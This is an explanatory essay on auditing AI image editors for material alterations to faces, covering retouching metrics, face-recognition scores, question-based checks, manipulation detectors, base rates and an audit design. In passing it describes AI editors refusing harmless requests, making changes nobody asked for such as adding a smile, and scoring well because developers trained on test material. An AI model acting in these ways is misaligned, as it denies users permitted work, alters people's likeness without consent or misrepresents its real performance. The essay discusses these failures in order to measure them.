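The most valuable cases would be pairs that are nearly identical. In one pair, the same instruction would remove a pimple from one chin and a scar from another. In a second, the same edit would be meant for a family album in one case and a newspaper in the other. For training the editor itself, both pictures in a pair should be equally well lit and differ only in whether the person's mole was kept. A model couldn't get such pairs right by reacting to keywords or by preferring the prettier face.

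The raters should include people with visible differences, and nobody should ask them which picture looks nicer. When raters disagree, the record should keep each answer. If two would ask about a scar and one would simply remove it, the disagreement helps show how sure the tool should be. The set also needs a large share of harmless requests on alarming-looking pictures, to discourage needless refusals. *OVERT* (2025) collects 4,600 harmless prompts of roughly this kind for picture generators, but it includes no photographs to edit.

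The bad examples may be hard to make. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes a benchmark that was meant to include safe pictures edited into harmful ones and the reverse, but Nano Banana wouldn't produce explicitly harmful content, so the edits could only go from harmful to safe. Most material alterations are milder, such as adding a smile, and a commercial editor will usually make them. For the rest, a human retoucher with ordinary software would be slower but would change only the feature in question, which an AI editor can't yet guarantee.

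## Measuring whether an edit crossed the line

Once developers have trained an image editor to follow a rule about retouching, someone has to check that it does. Software can measure how much a picture changed, and sometimes what changed, but nothing can directly measure whether an edit is material, because that depends on what a viewer would believe. Deciding that takes human judgment or a written rule.

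### Measures that need the original

The simplest measure is the average squared difference between matching pixels in the two pictures. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels out of 255 gives a score of 400. Replacing a face that fills 2 per cent of the frame, with each pixel there changing by 40 levels, gives 0.02 × 1,600, or 32. The harmless brightening therefore scores more than twelve times as high as the face replacement.

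Pixel differences help predict whether people will notice an edit. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* calculated the average difference in colour and lightness between each of 30 manipulated photographs and its original. People detected the manipulations better when that difference was larger, but an edit that nobody notices can be the most misleading kind.

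A perceptual distance is designed to match human vision more closely. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) compared measures on the task of choosing which of two image patches looks more like a third. In their examples, the traditional formulas disagreed with people, while the internal features of neural networks agreed with them surprisingly well. Their measure, LPIPS, compares a network's responses to the two pictures instead of their pixels, but it still measures only how alike the pictures look. Turning a portrait black and white changes its look a great deal without changing what it shows about the sitter, while slightly curling the corner of the mouth barely changes its look but can make a grieving person appear to smirk.

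Identity similarity, the score from a face-recognition model, is better at showing whether the face still belongs to the same person. In *FED-Bench* (2026), a test of software that edits facial expressions, the recognition model ArcFace agreed with human judgements of identity more often than the other measures of the face. But it performed near chance at measuring how much an expression had changed, while a measure based on LPIPS was right 74 per cent of the time. This measure divides the change the software made by the change in a correct example, so a result far below 1 means the software did too little and one far above 1 means it did too much. An auditor therefore needs a correct example to use it.

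*LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged pictures of faces, treats a similarity above 0.6 as a match, as researchers often do. That threshold tests whether two pictures show the same person, and a beautified face can pass it easily. The score also depends on the comparison photograph. Nair and colleagues compared each edited face with several photographs of the same celebrity and kept the highest score. This makes sense when the requested edit turns the head, but if one of the photographs were ten years old, an edit that made the person look ten years younger might score very well.

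Landmark movement is measured from points that software places on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the jaw. The auditor lines up the original and edited faces, measures how far each point has moved and divides by the distance between the eyes. If the eyes are 100 pixels apart and the jaw points have moved inwards by 4 pixels, the jaw has narrowed by 4 per cent of that distance on each side. Lightening the skin scores zero because it doesn't move any points. Averaging can also hide a smile. If two of 68 points move by 8 pixels and the rest stay still, the average movement is about a quarter of a pixel. *LaTo* (2025), which uses landmarks to control edits to faces, found them less reliable when the head was at an extreme angle and something hid part of the face.

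### Kee and Farid's retouching metric

Kee and Farid (2011), in *A Perceptual Metric for Photo Retouching*, made the first attempt to combine such measurements into one rating. Several countries were then considering mandatory labels for retouched photographs, and the researchers wanted a number for how far a picture had strayed from reality. Farid said in Live Science's *'Perfect' Celebrity Photos to Get Reality Check* that the software was in effect "reverse-engineering the manipulations that a photo retoucher has made". Their patent, Farid and Kee (2015), *Perceptual Rating of Digital Image Retouching*, describes the full method.

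The software starts with geometry. For each small region of the original, O, it looks for the stretch, rotation and shift that best match it to the retouched picture, R:

c·O(x, y) + b = R(m₁x + m₂y + tₓ, m₃x + m₄y + t_y)

The four m terms stretch, rotate or skew the region, and the two t terms shift it. The terms c and b absorb changes in contrast and brightness, so the software doesn't count a change of light as movement. The result is a map of arrows showing how far the retoucher moved each part of the person. The software gives most weight to movement across an edge, such as the outline of a waist, because people notice that movement more.

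It then calculates eight numbers:

- **Face shape:** the average movement in the face and how much the movement varies (its standard deviation).
- **Body shape:** the same two numbers for the body. The bust, waist and thighs count double, and the head and hair count half.
- **Facial detail:** the average and standard deviation of structural similarity, a standard measure of whether local contrast and patterns match.
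- **Blurring and sharpening:** the average and standard deviation of a number that is positive where the retoucher blurred the face and negative where they sharpened it. The software gets it by finding the filter, nine pixels square, that best turns the original skin into the retouched skin.

To learn how these numbers relate to human judgement, Kee and Farid collected 468 pairs of photographs, mostly from the websites of retouchers advertising their work. They recruited 390 people online and first showed them 20 pairs to give them a sense of the range. Each person then rated 70 pairs for how different the person looked, from 1 ("very similar") to 5 ("very different"). Each pair received about 50 ratings. Participants could switch freely between the two pictures. They also rated five pairs three times each, and the researchers excluded the roughly 9.5 per cent of participants who answered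 inconsistently and hardly ever switched.

The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the average rating from the eight numbers. They trained it on 467 pairs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pair. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings, accounting for about 64 per cent of the variation. The average error was 0.30 points and the largest was 1.19, and 81 per cent of predictions were within half a point. The correlation was 0.58 using only the best of the eight numbers, average movement in the face, compared with 0.52 for structural similarity alone and 0.30 for mean squared error alone.

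The metric's worst predictions show that it doesn't fully capture how an edit affects viewers. It rated the removal of a boy's blemishes too high, because many pixels had changed although he looked much the same to people. It rated three other edits too low: a man's face made more symmetrical, a woman given make-up, and a man given teeth. Adding teeth alters few pixels but can change what viewers believe about a person's health or mood. The smile that an AI platform gave Mischa Anouk Smith would probably score too low for the same reason.

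The metric would also be weak at detecting skin lightening. It uses only brightness, not colour, and its structural measure leaves out overall brightness because that hadn't affected people's ratings. If an editor lightened a face evenly, the eight numbers might hardly change. The design was reasonable for fashion pictures in 2011, but it would be a serious fault in a test of today's editors, given what Seo and colleagues found.

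Participants rated how different somebody looked, not whether the edit would mislead anyone. Removing a pimple and removing a small scar might both get a 2, even if only one of the edits would mislead viewers. The rating suits laws like Norway's on retouched advertising, which depend on how much a body changed, but it can't replace a judgement about whether an edited news picture is misleading.

The metric has been hard to reproduce. According to Nikvand, Wang and colleagues in *Information Distance based Photoshop Metric*, Kee and Farid never published their code. Nikvand and colleagues tested two other groups' versions on the original photographs, and the correlation was below 0.30 for both. Their own first version did no better, but its correlation rose to 0.57 after they made the blur filter symmetrical and measured movement across edges, two steps described in Farid and Kee's patent.

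Nikvand and colleagues then built a simpler metric based on how much information is needed to describe the changes. They report a correlation of 0.76, but when they split the photographs at random into training and test sets 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.65. The metric handled changes of shape well but complicated filters badly. For one picture that people rated 4.62, it predicted 3.31.

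### Asking both pictures the same questions

Software can check whether an edit changed the facts shown in a photo, rather than measure the size of the change. A model writes concrete questions about the original, such as whether there is a scar on the chin, and answers them separately for the original and the edited version. The auditor then counts the answers that changed.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) uses a version of this to check AI edits. For each edit, a language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions covering "static facts" that should stay the same and "dynamic facts" that the edit should have changed. A second model answers them by examining the edited picture, and the software rejects the edit if any answer is wrong. The questions are concrete because models are worse at answering abstract ones, such as whether an image is safe. Whether an edit is material is a similarly abstract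 question.

*CREval* (2026) has a model write at least five non-overlapping questions about the important elements of the original. The questions must cover secondary details as well as the main subject. For a portrait, the instructions should name scars, moles, skin tone and teeth, because the model might otherwise leave out a detail as minor as a mole.

Suppose a tool has only to brighten the hypothetical photograph of the councillor at the library protest. The check might come out like this:

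| Question | Original | Edited | Did anyone request the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is her face in shadow? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is there a scar on her chin? | Yes | No | No |
| Is her mouth closed? | Yes | Yes | No change |
| How many people are in front of the placard? | 2 | 2 | No change |
| Can you read the placard? | No | Yes | No |

Knowing that three answers about the image changed, and that nobody requested two of those changes, is far more useful than knowing the average pixel difference. The written rule has to determine how serious each change is, because a count doesn't show that one missing person matters more than ten altered buttons.

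False differences become more likely as the list of questions grows. If a model gets 3 per cent of yes-or-no answers wrong, independently each time, its answers about an unchanged feature will differ between the original and edited pictures about 6 per cent of the time. With 20 questions, the chance of at least one false difference is then about 70 per cent. Repeating any question whose answer changed, using an enlarged crop of that part of the picture, would remove many of these false differences.

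Yes-or-no questions also miss changes of degree. Slimming a waist by 14 per cent may not change the answer to any question on the list, so the check also needs landmark or outline measurements.

Li and colleagues tested a related procedure from start to finish. They asked vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to describe what had changed between the pictures in each of 400 pairs. A simple program then checked each description against a mock policy that prohibited changing facial features or skin tone, and adding, removing or replacing a person or a sensitive object such as a weapon. People had judged that 35 of the pairs broke the policy.

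GPT-4o, the best of the four models, correctly rejected 31 of the 35 pairs with violations and wrongly rejected 5 other pairs. When the researchers let it revise its description using similarity scores and a map of where the pictures differed, it caught 33 violations, still with 5 wrong rejections. All four models caught more violations with this extra evidence, though these are older models and 35 violations is a small number. One model wrongly described a person as having been removed from a picture whose content was unchanged, and it repeated the error when given the evidence. The researchers suspect that its instructions biased it toward finding edits.

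Like FIRM, the experiment supports describing the changes first and judging them separately. The mock policy would be too crude for family pictures because it forbids removing any stranger from a beach photo.

### When there is no original

A moderator or newspaper reader usually has only the finished picture. Software can check it for traces of processing but can't detect that a scar is missing, because a chin without a scar looks normal.

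The most relevant detector is 2CAP, which Li and colleagues describe in the same paper, from November 2026. It examines a picture through two channels. The camera channel looks for fine patterns of noise and frequency that a camera's sensor and processing leave. Its developers trained this channel on about 208,000 image entries to place camera pictures close together in its internal space and edited ones further away. The semantic channel uses an existing model, SigLIP2, to represent what is in the scene.

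Different edits should disturb the channels differently. AI retouching should disturb the camera traces but leave the scene intact. Local tampering should also change part of the scene, and a fully synthetic picture never had camera traces. A small network combines the channels and classifies each picture as camera-captured, retouched, tampered or fully synthetic.

The researchers tested the software on 3,200 pictures, 800 from each class. In the table, AUC is the chance that the software ranks a picture from a given class above one from outside it, averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a class that the software finds with how often it is right when it assigns a picture to that class. A perfect score on either is 1.

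| Version of 2CAP | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels, learned weights | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Both channels, fixed equal weights | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| Both channels, simply joined together | 0.977 | 0.890 |
| Semantic channel only | 0.938 | 0.781 |
| Camera channel only | 0.939 | 0.775 |

Combining the channels clearly helped on this test, but having the software learn how much weight to give each one did not. The best rival method reached an F1 of 0.767, though the rival methods were trained somewhat differently, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

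2CAP did especially well on retouched pictures, with an F1 of 0.964. "Retouching" here means AI imitations of four camera effects, such as background blur, and all the examples came from one dataset. Li and colleagues say portraits fall outside the scope they have validated. The result therefore gives no evidence that 2CAP can recognise smoothed skin, a narrowed jaw or a missing mole, let alone tell which of these edits matters.

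The paper's extra tests are also discouraging. In one, 2CAP misclassified 37.5 per cent of unprocessed camera pictures, mostly as tampered. In another, software without AI produced the same four camera effects, and 2CAP classified 81 to 93 per cent of the results as retouched. A "retouched" label therefore isn't evidence that someone used AI.

The most revealing test used 100 scenes, each in four versions: the camera original, an AI-retouched copy, a copy with an object removed, and a synthetic picture made from a caption. 2CAP's accuracy fell to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25. It recognised 99 per cent of the retouched pictures but only 4 per cent of the camera originals and 8 per cent of the copies with an object removed. In the main test, the classes came from different collections of photographs, so the software had probably learned partly to recognise the collection. Li and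 colleagues, who developed 2CAP and published these results, warn about this risk themselves.

### Finding the edited area

Other detectors try to locate edits within an image. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on AUDITS, a collection of 530,640 news and everyday photographs, most of them altered with one of 11 AI techniques. The edits remove, insert or replace objects, and the replacement is often the same kind of object, such as a different cat.

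Performance depended heavily on whether a detector had met similar material in training. These are the AUC scores, out of 100, for a detector called MMFusion on edited news pictures, where 50 is guessing:

| Training pictures | Editing techniques seen in training | New editing techniques |
|---|---|---|
| News | 96.8 | 73.8 |
| Everyday photographs | 88.6 | 56.5 |

A new editing technique hurt the detector more than a new source of photographs, and the two together left it little better than chance. Methods designed to help models handle unfamiliar data didn't reliably help. This is a serious weakness because companies release new editors every few months. The table also covers only edited pictures. When the researchers added unedited ones and used a slightly different scoring method, the best figure in the table fell from 96.8 to 83.0.

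Nichols and colleagues also had to decide what counts as edited, because the AI techniques often changed pixels outside the selected area. They compared each result with its original and classed a pixel outside the area as ambiguous if its mean squared difference exceeded 0.0025, which corresponds to a change of roughly 5 per cent of the brightness scale. A detector that flagged such a pixel received only half the usual penalty. In an audit of an editor, those pixels are the ones to check first, since they may contain changes that nobody requested.

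The researchers also ran a survey in which three people rated each of 4,950 pictures, shown beside a copy with the relevant object highlighted. Among the edited news pictures, a majority of raters called 79 to 84 per cent manipulated, depending on the technique, and found the object realistic in 49 to 60 per cent. For everyday photographs, the paper gives identical figures for two different questions, which looks like a copying error. The highlighting may have made people suspicious, and the breakdown doesn't show how often they called an unedited picture manipulated.

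Detectors did hardly any better on edits that people found unrealistic than on edits they found convincing. The detector EVP, trained and tested on news pictures, had an AUC of 80.9 on the unconvincing edits and 80.7 on the convincing ones. Detectors evidently rely on different signs from the ones people notice, so a human check can catch some of what the software misses. Users will lose faith in a detector that fails to flag an obviously fake hand.

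Even a perfect map of the edited area wouldn't show whether the edit was material. It could show that someone had altered the space beside the councillor, but not whether they had removed a litter bin or the developer who wants the library's land.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Suppose an editing service handles 10,000 edits and 500 of them are material. Its detector catches 90 per cent of material alterations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of retouching. That sounds good, but the results would be:

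| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material alteration | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Retouching | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flags (49 per cent) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because retouching is nineteen times as common as material edits. If half of the edits were material, as they might be in a collection of pictures that readers had already reported, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A developer who tests on equal numbers of material edits and retouches will therefore get a much better result than users will.

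Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This detector classifies 94.75 per cent of the edits correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would get 95 per cent right.

For nine out of ten flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A second check of each flag could also achieve this. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 405 of the 450 correct flags and only about 24 of the 475 false ones. But the service would then catch 81 per cent of material alterations instead of 90. Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

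Whether 475 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the tool does next, as does the harm threshold for acting under doubt. It would be indefensible, for example, for the tool to publicly accuse 475 people of fabrication.

### An audit of a whole editor

An audit should test the editor as people use it, including any filters, questions and marks, and not only the model that draws the picture. The following plan is large enough to compare groups but still affordable:

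1. Recruit 200 people who agree to the use of altered versions of their photographs, with 40 in each of five bands of skin tone. Spread each band across adult ages, and make sure that half of the people in it have a visible difference.
2. Prepare two photographs of each person that differ in one respect, like the near-identical pairs suggested for a training set.
3. Write ten requests. Some should be plainly harmless, some material and some vague, and one should tell the editor to leave the picture as it is. State the intended use wherever the rule depends on it.
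4. Run every request five times on every photograph, which gives 20,000 results.
5. Have three people judge each result against the original, without knowing which editor made it.

The pairs show whether the editor responds to the right details. Its response to "clean up her skin" should change if the photo shows a scar instead of a pimple, but not if the woman has darker skin. The repeated runs show whether a result is consistent or due to chance, which the BBC Wales test couldn't do.

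Five runs on one face still provide evidence about only one person, so the auditor should calculate uncertainty by person, much as Li and colleagues did by original photograph in their test with matched scenes. Forty people per band is also a small sample. If an editor fails with none of the 40, its true failure rate could still be about 7 per cent.

Raters should be able to switch between the two pictures, because Farid and Kee found that people detect retouching better that way than when the pictures are side by side. They also need time to check details. *LaTo* suggests about 15 seconds per image in its questionnaire, which may be enough to recognise a face but not to check it for a missing mole. Each rater should first list what changed and then say whether it matters for the stated use. Repeating a few pictures without warning will show which raters are answering carelessly.

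The audit should report how far the raters agree, after allowing for chance. For two raters, Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people judge 100 edits, each calls 10 of them material, and they agree on 90. Only 5 of the 15 edits that at least one of them called material were called material by both. If they had answered at random in the same proportions, they would have been expected to agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82 per cent. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement and is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three raters. A low score may mean that the rule is unclear, in which case it would be unfair to blame the editor for breaking it.

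The auditor should then keep four counts apart:

| Count | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Material alterations that the editor treated as retouching, as a share of all material alterations | It removes a scar from an official portrait without asking |
| False alarms | Retouching that the editor treated as material, as a share of all retouching | It puts a visible label on a brightened holiday picture |
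| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that the editor refused, as a share of all harmless requests | It won't brighten a picture of a protest |
| Unrequested changes | Results with a change that nobody requested, as a share of all edited pictures | It adds a smile along with a dog |

A needless refusal is also a false alarm, but it should be counted separately because it hinders the user much more than a needless label does. A single combined score would hide such differences. For example, an editor that refused every request would be useless, yet it would have no misses and no unrequested changes.

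The auditor also has to record whether the editor made the requested change. Seo and colleagues argue for judging this separately from whether the edit preserved the person's appearance. To prevent changes to a person's apparent race, they added a written description of the person to the request, but this also made the edits less successful.

Each count should be reported for every group as well as on average. Suppose one user in ten has a visible difference, and an editor alters 20 per cent of their faces but only 2 per cent of other faces. The average would be about 4 per cent, which would look acceptable even though the editor was failing the people with the most at stake.

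Automatic measures can extend the audit to more pictures if the developer hasn't trained the editor on the same measures. *LAFR* kept ArcFace out of training for this reason, because training against a recognition model improves that model's score whether or not the likeness gets better. An editor trained with an ArcFace penalty needs testing with a different recogniser and with people. The models that write and answer the factual questions should likewise differ from the ones that scored the editor's training examples.

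Nair and colleagues give a reason to check even an independent judge by hand. The automatic score is supposed to fall when an editor does too much, but it was still 0.8 out of 1 when one editor changed the hair colour along with the requested hairstyle.

Companies can replace the model behind an editor without changing the product's name, so the auditor should repeat the audit after every major update. The auditor should also keep some of the photographs secret, or developers may train on them and the next result will mean very little.
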